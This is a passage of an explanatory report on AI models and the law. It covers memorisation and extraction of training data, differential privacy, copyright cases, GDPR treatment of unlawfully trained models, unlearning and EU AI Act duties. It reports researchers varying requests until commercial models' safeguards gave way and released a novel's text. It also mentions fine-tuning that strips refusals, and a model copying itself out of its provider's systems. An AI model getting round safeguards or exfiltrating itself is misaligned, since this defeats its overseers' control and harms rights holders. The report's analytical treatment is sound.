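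Exact matching also misses passages that a model reproduces with small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) counts continuations that differ from the original by a few tokens. Repeated sampling can take about 100,000 attempts per passage to measure this. The paper's method follows only the most probable continuations, which takes about as much computation as 20 attempts and gives a minimum value for the risk. Counting near-verbatim matches raised the share of Wikipedia passages extractable from one model, OLMo 2 32B, from 1.42% to 2.57%. For some passages, the measured probability of extraction rose from zero to more than 0.85. How much deviation to allow depends on the information, because a missing comma doesn't change whom a biography describes, while one wrong digit makes a phone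 number useless.

### Commercial models and their safeguards

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether the safeguards around commercial models prevent extraction. In August and September 2025, they used four models that their developers have since replaced. They supplied the opening of a book, asked for the continuation and kept asking for more. Two of the models complied at once. The other two complied only after the researchers varied the request until the safeguards failed.

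| Model | Share of the first Harry Potter novel recovered | Did the researchers have to defeat safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Each figure comes from a single run, and the settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking of the models. Most experiments with other books recovered 10% of the text or less.

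GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter and refused to continue. Its 4% result reflects both the model and its safeguards, so it does not show how much of the novel the weights retain.

### Why a failed extraction does not prove absence

Extraction can fail even when the text is in the weights, for example because the model refuses or the prompt is too short. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. But parts of other books in the training data stayed below the threshold at every prompt length.

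A failed test still puts an upper limit on p. If 3,000 independent attempts with the same prompt and settings all fail, an examiner can be 95% confident that p is below 0.1% for that prompt and those settings, but can't extend that limit to a different prompt.

### Personal data that the weights never held

An examiner can also make the opposite mistake of treating every personal detail in an answer as something the weights retained. The EDPB's draft guidelines describe a bank that uses patterns in anonymised loan records to rate a new applicant, who was never in those records, as high risk. The rating is the applicant's personal data even though the loan records are not, as in the example of Connor and the colour green.

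The same thing happens when someone describes a neighbour's symptoms to a chatbot and it suggests a diagnosis. The diagnosis is personal data about the neighbour, even if it is wrong. The weights contributed general medical knowledge, and everything about the neighbour came from the prompt.

Information can also come from parts of the system other than the weights. KC and colleagues imagine a cancer survivor who tells a chatbot about her fear of a relapse, and the chatbot's memory feature saves details from the conversation. When she later asks for help with an insurance form, the chatbot drafts answers that mention regular hospital check-ups but not cancer, and the insurer's software rates her as a higher risk. Even a thorough examination of the weights would have found nothing about her, because the details were stored by the memory feature.

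Under the draft guidelines, the preferred way to show whether a conclusion about someone depends on that person's data is to trace how the conclusion arises. If the process is too opaque to trace, an organisation can instead compare results with and without the person's records. If it can do neither, for example because it has deleted the original data, it can show that the conclusion could have come from general knowledge, which creates a rebuttable presumption in its favour.

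Tracing is rarely practical for a large language model. The tests on Phi 4 approximate the comparison without retraining by using a model that never saw the books in place of a Llama model trained without them. But Phi 4 and Llama also differ in size and in the rest of their training, so a difference in results may have other causes.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the with-and-without difference in advance, for every record at once. Let M be a training procedure that involves chance, let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record, and let S be any set of possible weights files. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

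Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The factor e^ε limits how much more likely one record can make any outcome, and δ is a small additional allowance. For ε = 2, the factor is about 7.4. Suppose that, without John Smith's record, there is a 1% chance of ending up with a model that gives his correct address when asked. With his record, the chance is at most about 7.4%. This is a firm limit, but an authority might not consider the remaining risk insignificant.

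The formula compares probabilities across all the files that the procedure could produce, but a finished file comes from only one run. A procedure without any privacy protection could produce exactly the same numbers, by chance or design. The guarantee is therefore a claim about the file's origin, which supports a claim about its content, and an examiner cannot verify it from the file alone. The examiner also needs the training code, the settings and evidence that the developer used them.

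During training, each example in a batch pushes the model's weights in some direction. Developers usually implement differential privacy by capping the size of each push and adding random noise to the total, so that no single example has much influence on the result.

### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, at the time the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. It has one billion parameters and a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10, according to the technical report *VaultGemma* by Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025). The guarantee covers individual sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than individual people.

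Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in a blog post, also called *VaultGemma*, that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model will answer much as if it had never trained on that sequence. If many sequences contain the fact, the model can generally supply it. The factor for a group of k sequences is e^(kε). For five sequences and ε = 2 it is about 22,000, which rules out almost nothing. The EDPB's comparison removes everything about John Smith, and a local politician of that name might appear in hundreds of sequences. VaultGemma's guarantee therefore fits the EDPB's comparison only for people whose data fall within a single sequence.

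Measured memorisation also depends on which passages are tested. Google's researchers sampled about a million passages from VaultGemma's training data and detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model they tested showed some. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, then tested VaultGemma on about 14,500 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. It completed 7.6% of them exactly on the first try and 9.8% within five tries. Gemma 2 2B, which is twice the size and was trained without differential privacy, completed 10.9% and 13.6%. The two findings are compatible because the privacy guarantee is weakest for repeated text, and a random sample contains little of it.

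Diwan and colleagues also gave VaultGemma 200 simple prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names. Two of the answers matched real people. Without access to the training data, the researchers could not tell whether the model had memorised these details or made them up and happened to be right.

The protection greatly reduced the model's quality. VaultGemma correctly answered 11.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, while Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size without differential privacy, answered 39.8%. Google says VaultGemma's overall performance is comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

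Differential privacy may also lead models to make more false statements. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues trained an older model, GPT-J 6B, on recent Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same topics. On AI topics, an automated checker found support for 37.7% of the model's claims after ordinary training and 31.6% after training with ε = 8. VaultGemma also did worse than ordinary Gemma models. The topics were scientific and technical, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to facts about people. If they do, a developer who uses differential privacy could reduce one problem under the GDPR but worsen another, since the regulation also requires personal data to be accurate.

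### Memorised works in court

Courts have mostly dealt with memorisation in copyright cases, where they had to decide whether a model that can reproduce a work contains a copy of it. In November 2025, courts in Munich and London gave different answers within a week of each other.

The German music rights society GEMA had sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court compared the answers with the originals and found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that both the memorised lyrics and the answers were infringing copies. OpenAI's appeal was pending when Ahmed and colleagues published their study in January 2026.

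The same court ruled against Suno, an American company whose model generates music, in July 2026. Rath (2026) reports in *Klage der Gema* that it ordered the company to pay damages. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court considered research on extraction and likened the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which holds a recognisable copy of a work without preserving every detail. Nolte and colleagues use the same comparison for personal data. But copyright protects how an author expresses something, while data protection law covers the information itself. A model that paraphrases a news report about someone's bankruptcy may not infringe the newspaper's copyright, but it still discloses the bankruptcy.

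The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator made by Stability AI. The photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim about training, which had taken place outside the UK. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court rejected this argument because the weights did not store Getty's photographs.

The Munich and London courts described models differently, which The Freelance sees as a direct contradiction, but they also had different evidence. GEMA relied on lyrics that the model had output. Getty argued that it was enough that making the model had involved copying photographs, even if the weights did not hold any. The London judgment is therefore weak authority for a model from which someone has extracted whole works. Getty's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent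 Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

Extraction evidence has also mattered in the United States. Ahmed and colleagues note that in the first two rulings there on training, both from 2025, the judges found no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce the claimants' books. J.K. Rowling could have offered much stronger evidence against Meta than Richard Kadrey, the author of *Sandman Slim*, who was one of the claimants.

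Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice has suggested Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright. The case concerns Gemini and news articles, and the adviser's opinion does not bind the judges. Even if they follow it, liability for an answer would not by itself mean that the weights are a copy of the article, since a chatbot can also reproduce an article it has just retrieved from the web.

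## Whether unlawful training makes the finished model unlawful

A fertility clinic trains a small language model on patients' records with their consent. It fixes every setting, including the source of random numbers, so that repeating the training on the same hardware produces the same weights. A departing employee copies the records and the code, repeats the training at home and gets a file that matches the clinic's bit for bit, so nobody could tell the two apart by examining them. If the clinic's model reveals a patient's diagnosis, the other one does too.

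The clinic processed the records lawfully, but the former employee did not. A data protection authority could order the former employee to erase the weights while the clinic keeps using its identical copy. Two identical files can therefore differ in legal status, and an origin claim can be true of only one of them.

The legal consequences are harder to determine when a start-up buys the former employee's file without knowing it was stolen, then builds a product on it.

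### When the origin still matters

The EDPB addressed the general question in the 2024 Opinion that contains its test for anonymity. The Opinion covers only training without a valid legal basis, not other breaches such as failing to inform people. It distinguishes three situations by whether the weights still contain personal data and who is using the model.

If a developer trains a model unlawfully, leaves personal data in the weights and then offers the model as a service, the EDPB does not treat the service as automatically unlawful. An authority has to decide whether training and operation serve separate purposes, and how far the lack of a legal basis for training affects the lawfulness of the service. If the developer relies on legitimate interest to run the service, it must weigh that interest against the interests of the people whose data the model contains. The unlawful training is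 a factor in that assessment, partly because those people may not expect the developer to go on using their data. An order about the training can also stop the service indirectly, since a developer that must delete certain data is not allowed to keep processing them in the model.

If another organisation deploys the model, authorities assess its conduct separately from the developer's. The EDPB expects the deployer to have made an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained the model unlawfully. The deployer should check where the data came from, including whether they came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. After such a finding, the deployer cannot plausibly claim that it didn't know. How thorough the check must be depends partly on the risk to the people whose data went into the model. A company that lets the public type any name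 into a chatbot should therefore check more thoroughly than one that uses the same weights internally to sort invoices.

The start-up bought a model trained on fertility records without asking how the seller had obtained them. Asking would have helped, but the EDPB does not promise that a careful check makes a deployment lawful, and patients could still demand erasure.

The provider's declaration of conformity can make the deployer's check easier. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system signs this declaration, which includes a statement of compliance with EU data protection law. The EDPB allows authorities to take the declaration into account but does not regard it as conclusive, because the provider makes it itself. Filters and access limits that the deployer cannot bypass can also make the check easier, and they count in the deployer's favour. A customer who uses the model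 through an API is more likely to have these than one who downloads the weights.

In the remaining situation, the developer trained the model unlawfully but made it anonymous before anyone deployed it. According to the EDPB, the GDPR then does not apply to operating the model, so the unlawful training should not affect later use by the developer or anyone else. Authorities assess any processing of users' prompts separately.

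So under European data protection law, unlawful training affects later users only if the model contains personal data. A developer could scrape personal data without a legal basis, train a model from which none of it can be recovered, and give that model to customers, who may use it freely. Hamburg's data protection authority had reached this conclusion for all language models, but the EDPB limits it to those that pass the anonymity test.

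Authorities can still act against the developer for unlawful training, and the EDPB's list of possible measures includes erasing the model. The EDPB does not explain whether an authority could order this for a model that is anonymous and therefore otherwise outside the GDPR.

### What a European authority can order

An authority that finds unlawful training can act without waiting for a complaint. It can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, the EDPB accepts that the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, provided this is proportionate. The authority can weigh the risks to people, the seriousness of the breach, the volume of data, the technical and financial feasibility of the measure, and whether retraining would solve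 the problem.

Weighing feasibility probably favours the owners of large models. The clinic's former employee could retrain a small model in a day, whereas retraining a general-purpose model may take months and be very expensive. The same breach might therefore lead to deletion of the small model but a fine for the large model's owner.

An order also binds only the party that receives it. When a controller erases data, Article 19 of the GDPR requires it to notify those who received the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A developer that has licensed its weights to a dozen banks can notify all of them, but if it has published the weights for anyone to download, it does not know whom to notify.

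### American orders to delete models

In several settlements, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required companies to delete models because of how they obtained the data. This goes further than the EDPB's approach suggests.

| Company and year | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | A photo app misled users about its use of facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts | Those photos, faceprints made without express consent, and facial recognition models developed with users' photos |
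| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | A weight-loss app collected children's data without properly informing parents and getting their consent | The children's data, and algorithms derived from them |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | A pharmacy chain's facial recognition falsely marked customers as likely shoplifters, and the chain did not take reasonable steps to prevent this | Customers' images, and models and algorithms derived from them |

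In the Everalbum and WW cases, the companies had to delete their models because of how the models were made. The FTC did not have to show that the weights retained anyone's face or eating habits. Even an anonymous model would have had to be deleted, because the remedy, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement, was meant to deprive the company of what it had gained from the data.

The Rite Aid order differs because the FTC objected mainly to the use of a system that sent staff after innocent customers. Besides requiring the company to delete models derived from its images, the order banned it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The deletion duty would not have covered a model that a supplier had trained entirely on photos from other sources, but the ban would still have stopped Rite Aid from using that model for surveillance.

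All three companies settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could force an unwilling company to delete a model. The models were also specialised, so it is uncertain how an order covering models derived "in part" from certain data would apply to a general-purpose model if the unlawful data made up a millionth of its training text.

American policy has since become more favourable to developers. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for a review of past FTC orders, and for changing or setting aside any that unduly burden AI innovation. That December the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The order had restricted a service but had not required Rytr to delete a model. The FTC reasoned that a tool's potential for misuse does not make it illegal. That reasoning does not apply to orders like Everalbum's, which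 responded to how the company had obtained its data. But the reversal suggests that the FTC is less willing to impose broad remedies on AI companies.

### Restricting the service and leaving the model

Italy's action against ChatGPT shows how an authority can object to a model's training and still leave the model in use. On 30 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. In April the authority set conditions for lifting the restriction. OpenAI had to explain its use of personal data, base its training on consent or legitimate interest rather than on a contract, and plan age checks. It also had to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, object to the use of their data for training. They also had to be able to request correction of false statements the chatbot made about them,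 or erasure if correction was technically infeasible.

The service returned to Italy on 28 April. The conditions did not require OpenAI to delete or retrain its models, which had stayed in use elsewhere. This outcome was mild, given that Italy's data protection code, as the EDPB points out, prohibits the use of data processed in breach of the rules. If the weights contained such data, the code, read strictly, would have kept the model out of Italy whatever OpenAI changed in the service.

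European regulators also sought deletion in the Clearview AI cases, but their demands covered different things. Clearview uses a trained network to calculate faceprints from photographs it has scraped. In 2021 Hamburg's authority moved to make the company delete the faceprint of one man who had complained. In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined it €20 million and ordered it to delete the data of people in their countries. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

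These measures concerned the photographs and the faceprints. Deleting a faceprint is technically simple, because each one is a separate record calculated from a particular image. The network can remain intact, as it did under the American settlement that let Clearview sell its algorithm without the database. But if Clearview's crawler later finds another photograph of the man in Hamburg, the network can calculate a new faceprint, so deletion protects him only if the company also stops collecting photographs.

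This approach works less well for a language model that has memorised someone's address. There is no separate record to delete, so an authority has to choose between restricting the service and requiring a change to the weights.

### Supervision before training

Regulators can avoid that choice if they intervene before the developer trains the model. Ireland's Data Protection Commission reviews its supervision of AI products between 2021 and 2025 in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). The Commission is the lead authority for many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. It describes its supervision as voluntary engagement, separate from complaints and formal inquiries. It tries to influence product design before companies start processing data, and to identify serious risks before launch. The number of AI products it supervised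 this way rose significantly, partly because of generative AI.

Before training, a developer can drop a questionable source by removing it from a list, but doing so afterwards might mean repeating months of work. Early supervision is therefore well suited to problems with where data came from, though it depends on companies coming forward. The evidence it produces is in correspondence between the company and the regulator, so someone who downloads the finished weights cannot tell from them what the regulator recommended or whether the developer complied.

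### Removing data from weights

An order to erase personal data from a model is effective only if someone can carry it out. The most reliable method is to delete the data from the training set and retrain the model from scratch. The developer must first find every document that contains the information, which is difficult if hundreds of web pages mention the same person.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to reduce the computation needed for retraining. The developer divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each part, and combines the models' answers. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model whose data included it. With 20 equal parts, this takes about a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain all the models. The method suits classifiers, whose answers are easy to combine by voting. Developers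 of large language models, however, usually train one set of weights on all the data, so any record may have influenced any weight.

Approximate unlearning avoids retraining from scratch. The developer trains the finished model a little further to make the unwanted text less likely, while trying to preserve its other abilities. This produces a different file, but no one can be sure that the information is gone. Nolte and colleagues had a similar problem when they edited GPT-J to change its answer about the US president. A reworded question brought back the old answer.

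Ordinary processing of the weights can also undo the change. Many people who download a model quantise it, which means rounding the weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested methods designed to remove information without damaging the rest of the model. On average, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% after rounding to four bits. The unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding them could give the same values as rounding the original weights. A developer could test a model, find little of the unwanted information and publish the model, and users who quantised it could then recover most of that information by accident.

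An output filter is quick to install and easy to update, but it leaves the weights unchanged. The EDPB lists filters and post-training suppression among the measures that can help a company justify processing based on legitimate interest. It warns against confusing these extra measures with what the GDPR already requires, so a filter alone does not satisfy a valid erasure request.

### Could the same weights have arisen without the record?

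If a developer says it has retrained its model without John Smith's record, an examiner may be unable to confirm this from the weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) explain why in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*.

In ordinary training, the software averages the changes that the examples in a batch would make to the weights. For a single weight, a batch of three examples might give changes of 1, 3 and 5, where the 5 comes from Smith's record. The average change is 3. Another batch, without Smith's record, might give changes of 2, 3 and 4, which also average 3. Both batches lead to the same new value, so nobody can tell from that value which batch the developer used.

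Real models have many weights, and a substitute batch has to match the average change for all of them at once. Thudi and colleagues searched many random batches for close matches and, for small image classifiers, reproduced training steps with only a small error. A developer could use this technique to forge a training log, replacing each batch that contained Smith's record with one that did not. It could then leave the weights unchanged and claim to have unlearned the record. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the procedure. An auditor needs evidence of the procedure the developer ran, which cryptographic proofs of training are meant to supply.

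The practical danger of forgery may be smaller than this suggests. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues (2023) worked out conditions under which no other batch can reproduce a training step exactly. The conditions held at every point they sampled, including points the earlier method would have classed as forgeable. They also found that small errors grew during further training until the final models differed noticeably. An auditor who has the training log and can repeat the training precisely may therefore detect a forgery, but this check can't be done with the finished weights alone.

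The argument has the most legal force for claims about a model's origin. A developer that says it trained without certain data needs records to prove it, and the GDPR already makes controllers responsible for demonstrating their compliance. But even a perfect log would not show whether the training was lawful. The fertility clinic and its former employee used the same records in the same order, so their logs would be identical, as would their weights. The two cases differ in the patients' consent, which no training procedure records.

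The argument is much weaker against claims about what the weights contain. If a model reliably gives Smith's home address, it is no defence that some contrived sequence of other batches could have produced the same file. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation compare the results of a process with and without a person's data, and a set of weights may be possible without Smith's record but vastly more likely with it. If no one can obtain anything about Smith from the weights, they may be anonymous with respect to Smith even if the developer used Smith's record.

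An authority that receives an erasure request can therefore try to extract the information from the model and, separately, ask for evidence that the developer retrained the model. A failed extraction is evidence that the model does not contain the information, but it does not prove retraining. Proof of retraining shows that the developer removed the requested record, but the same information may have remained in another document in the training data.

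### Proposed rules for sensitive data left in a model

The GDPR forbids processing special categories of data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. A collection of billions of web pages always contains some of this data, and the developer cannot ask everyone concerned for consent.

Under current law, the EDPB sees one possible limit on how the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to developers. Its guidelines on web scraping suggest that the Court of Justice's ruling in *GC and Others* may be relevant when a developer collects such data incidentally, according to an announcement republished by Europrivacy. In that case, the Court applied the prohibition to search engine operators only within the limits of their responsibilities, powers and capabilities, which in practice meant handling requests to remove links. However,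 a developer can't remove a fact from a model's weights as easily as a search engine can remove a link.

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would add an express exception for sensitive data that remain in AI training despite efforts to avoid them. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) sums up the conditions as "avoid–remove–protect". A developer must try not to collect such data and must remove any it finds. According to Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, the developer may keep the remaining data if removing them would take disproportionate effort, but must then protect them, including by keeping them out of the model's answers.

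The data protection authorities broadly supported this exception, although they opposed the Commission's new definition of personal data. In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EDPB and EDPS accepted that developers of general-purpose models cannot always avoid collecting sensitive data. They asked for several limits:

- The developer should have to document why deletion is impossible or disproportionate, taking account of current technology and the effect on the people concerned.
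- The exception should not cover sensitive data that the developer needs for its purpose, or data that users later type into prompts.
- The protection should continue throughout the model's development and prevent anyone from reusing the data for other purposes.

They also wanted developers to tell people about their right to object before training, where possible, because removing someone's data from a finished model may be technically difficult.

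The Council's position of October 2026 keeps the exception. KIberblick reports that the exception covers sensitive data only if they are in the training set incidentally, and that a company that finds any must delete them. If deletion is not technically possible, the company must keep the data from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's position is law yet.

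Retraining a model without a particular document is expensive, but it is nearly always technically possible if the developer still has the training data. A developer could therefore have to retrain if it may keep the data only when removing them is strictly impossible. If the test is disproportionate effort, the developer could usually install a filter instead. Neither test causes this problem for data that a developer finds before training, because it can delete them from the dataset.

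The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), argues that the Council's proposed article on legitimate interest would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, and that its safeguards only repeat duties companies already have. On KIberblick's narrower reading, companies would still have to weigh people's interests against their own. If noyb is right, far fewer models would have been trained unlawfully, and deployers would have less to check.

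For sensitive data, the proposed exception would make the lawfulness of keeping a model depend partly on the safeguards around it. A company that runs the model on its own servers could comply by blocking answers about a named person's illness, even though the weights still contain that information. If it then published the weights, it would give the information to third parties, who could run the model without the filter. The developer of an open-weight model could therefore rely on blocking only until it released the weights.

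## Laws that regulate the model itself

Data protection law applies to a model only if personal data was used to train it or remains in it, but the EU AI Act has a chapter that regulates general-purpose AI models themselves. The chapter's duties apply before anyone has chosen a use for the model and continue after another company builds it into a product. This chapter is the best support for the view that compliance can be a property of a model.

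Nannini and colleagues note that these are the only models the Act regulates directly; otherwise it regulates systems. If a start-up builds an agent on another company's general-purpose model, the Act applies to both the model and the agent, and the model's provider and the start-up each have their own duties.

### Which models the chapter covers

The Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform competently, which is hard to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

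Whether a model is general-purpose depends on what it can do, and the amount of computation used to train it is only a convenient indicator. A model trained with 10^24 operations exceeds the threshold but is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech well. A model below the threshold is still general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

A common estimate of the number of operations is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. The larger Apertus model has about 70 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations, well above the threshold.

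Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which in practice means those that match or exceed the most advanced models available. The current text of the Act, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets this test. Apertus was trained with slightly fewer operations than that.

Someone who downloads Apertus can count its weights but cannot read the number of training tokens from the file. The computation counted under the Commission's rules depends even more on how the developer worked. If a developer generates 100 synthetic passages, keeps them private and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for generating all 100. If the passages are publicly accessible, it need not count any of that computation. It also need not count the computation used to train a large model whose answers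 it uses to train a smaller one. In principle, two developers could produce the same weights, with one's total above the threshold and the other's below it.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, a provider may have to do this before training begins, so a model can have a legal classification before its weights exist.

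The provider can contest the classification by showing that the model is less capable than the computation suggests. It cannot argue that good safeguards make a highly capable model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of the provider's duties, not as grounds for exemption. An output filter therefore leaves the classification unchanged, which supports the idea of regulating the model itself. But the Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, so the same weights might meet the standard for classification one year and fall short of it two years later.

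### One legal model, many files

A "model" in this chapter can include several files. According to the European Commission, a model begins with the first large training run, and everything the provider does to it afterwards belongs to the same model. If a provider releases a model in March, trains it further in June and rounds its weights in September so that it runs on phones, the three resulting files contain different numbers but are legally one model.

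This makes sense for supervision, because a provider would otherwise need a new set of documents after every small change. It is less helpful to a customer who still runs the March file. The provider must keep its documentation up to date, so the current documents may describe a file the customer doesn't have.

### What the provider has to do

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four duties for providers of general-purpose models. *Article 55* adds four for models with systemic risk.

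| Duty | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| Document the model, its training and its test results for the authorities | How the provider made the model, and how it behaves |
| Inform companies that build the model into systems | The model's abilities and limits |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | How the provider makes the model, and its continuing conduct |
| Publish a summary of the training content | How the provider made the model |
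| Evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests (systemic risk only) | How the weights behave when someone runs them |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks (systemic risk only) | The provider's continuing conduct |
| Track and report serious incidents (systemic risk only) | The provider's continuing conduct |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure from cyberattacks (systemic risk only) | How the provider guards the file |

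None of these duties sets a standard that the weights themselves must meet. Providers must test the most advanced models adversarially, but the Act sets no score that a model has to reach. If two companies held identical weights, one could comply by documenting and testing its model while the other broke the law by doing neither.

The cybersecurity duty concerns the weights file most directly. The Commission treats theft of the weights as a serious incident that the provider must report, including when a model copies itself out of the provider's systems. But theft doesn't change the file, so the breach lies in how the provider protected it.

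Some duties also depend on the licence. A provider that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties in the table, unless the model poses systemic risk. The exemption does not apply if the licence forbids commercial use or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users, or if the model is available only on the provider's own site with paid advertisements. A provider could therefore become subject to documentation duties by changing the licence without changing the weights.

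Open-source providers still need a copyright policy and a training summary because, according to the Commission, releasing a model does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the provider respected copyright. The Commission thus acknowledges that a claim about a model's origin needs evidence from outside the weights.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers that had a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. They need not retrain the model or make it unlearn anything if that is impossible for actions already taken, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving it would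 be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify any such gap. An older model can therefore comply with this chapter even if nobody can fully account for its training data.

### Reusing safety evidence

A recognised way for providers to show that they meet these duties is to follow the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. However, the European Parliament and Council noted in the 2026 amendment that such codes do not create a presumption of conformity. Under the Act, only European harmonised standards will do that.

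The Code's safety chapter lets a provider rely partly on one model's risk assessment when assessing another. If a reference model has been through a full risk assessment with acceptable results, the provider may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk under three conditions. The provider must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick tests of the relevant capabilities, apart from negligible differences. The provider must also know of no difference in architecture, behaviour, safeguards or available tools that would foreseeably increase the risk. If all three conditions hold, the provider can, for example, skip the outside evaluation that the Code otherwise expects.

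Suppose a provider has thoroughly tested a large model for its ability to help with biological weapons and then releases a smaller one that does worse on every relevant test. Repeating the full assessment would add little. But if the provider connects the smaller model to laboratory software that the larger one could not use, the earlier evidence may no longer be enough, even though the smaller model's weights have not changed.

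The provider also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, which it usually has only for models it built itself, so a rival that releases a near-copy of a well-tested model can rarely rely on the original's results. Quick tests are also a weak point because they may miss some of a model's abilities.

### When someone else changes the model

A company that modifies another company's model may become a provider itself. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that not every modification should count as creating a new model. Under the guidelines, this depends on whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines again use computation as the indicator, and the modifier normally becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model.

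A third of the training compute for the larger Apertus model is about 2.1 × 10^24 operations. If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the general threshold. That threshold is 10^23 operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and 10^25 for one with systemic risk. A company modifying a model like Apertus without that information would take on duties at about 3.3 × 10^22 operations, less than a sixtieth of the compute otherwise required. A developer that keeps its training figures secret can thus create duties for customers who modify its model.

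A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on all the safety duties.

The Commission concedes that few modifications now reach a third of the original computation, and expects the test to matter more in future. It says it uses a proportion because a given change takes more computation in a larger model. But the amount of computation is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. A short round of fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals with a tiny fraction of the original computation. Someone who does this and publishes the result may have increased the risk considerably without meeting the test for a provider. The Commission calls the test indicative, so it could still treat that person as a provider, though anyone who had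 relied on the guidelines would have grounds to object.

### A protein model that falls outside

The definition of a general-purpose model can also leave out a model that is powerful within one field. ESM3, a family of models from EvolutionaryScale, works with proteins much as a language model works with text. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Biologists can use it to design vaccines and treatments.

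*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3 could also help someone make a biological weapon. The paper divides an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier. These are the paper's own estimates, based on the model's documentation rather than experiments. The paper also cites researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add to the real-world risk.

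If the risk is real, the Act does little about it. Under the Commission's test, a general-purpose model must generate language or turn text into images or video, whereas ESM3 produces proteins. The Commission may designate a model as a systemic risk even below 10^25 operations, and the Act's criteria for doing so mention biological sequences. But it can designate only general-purpose models, which excludes ESM3.

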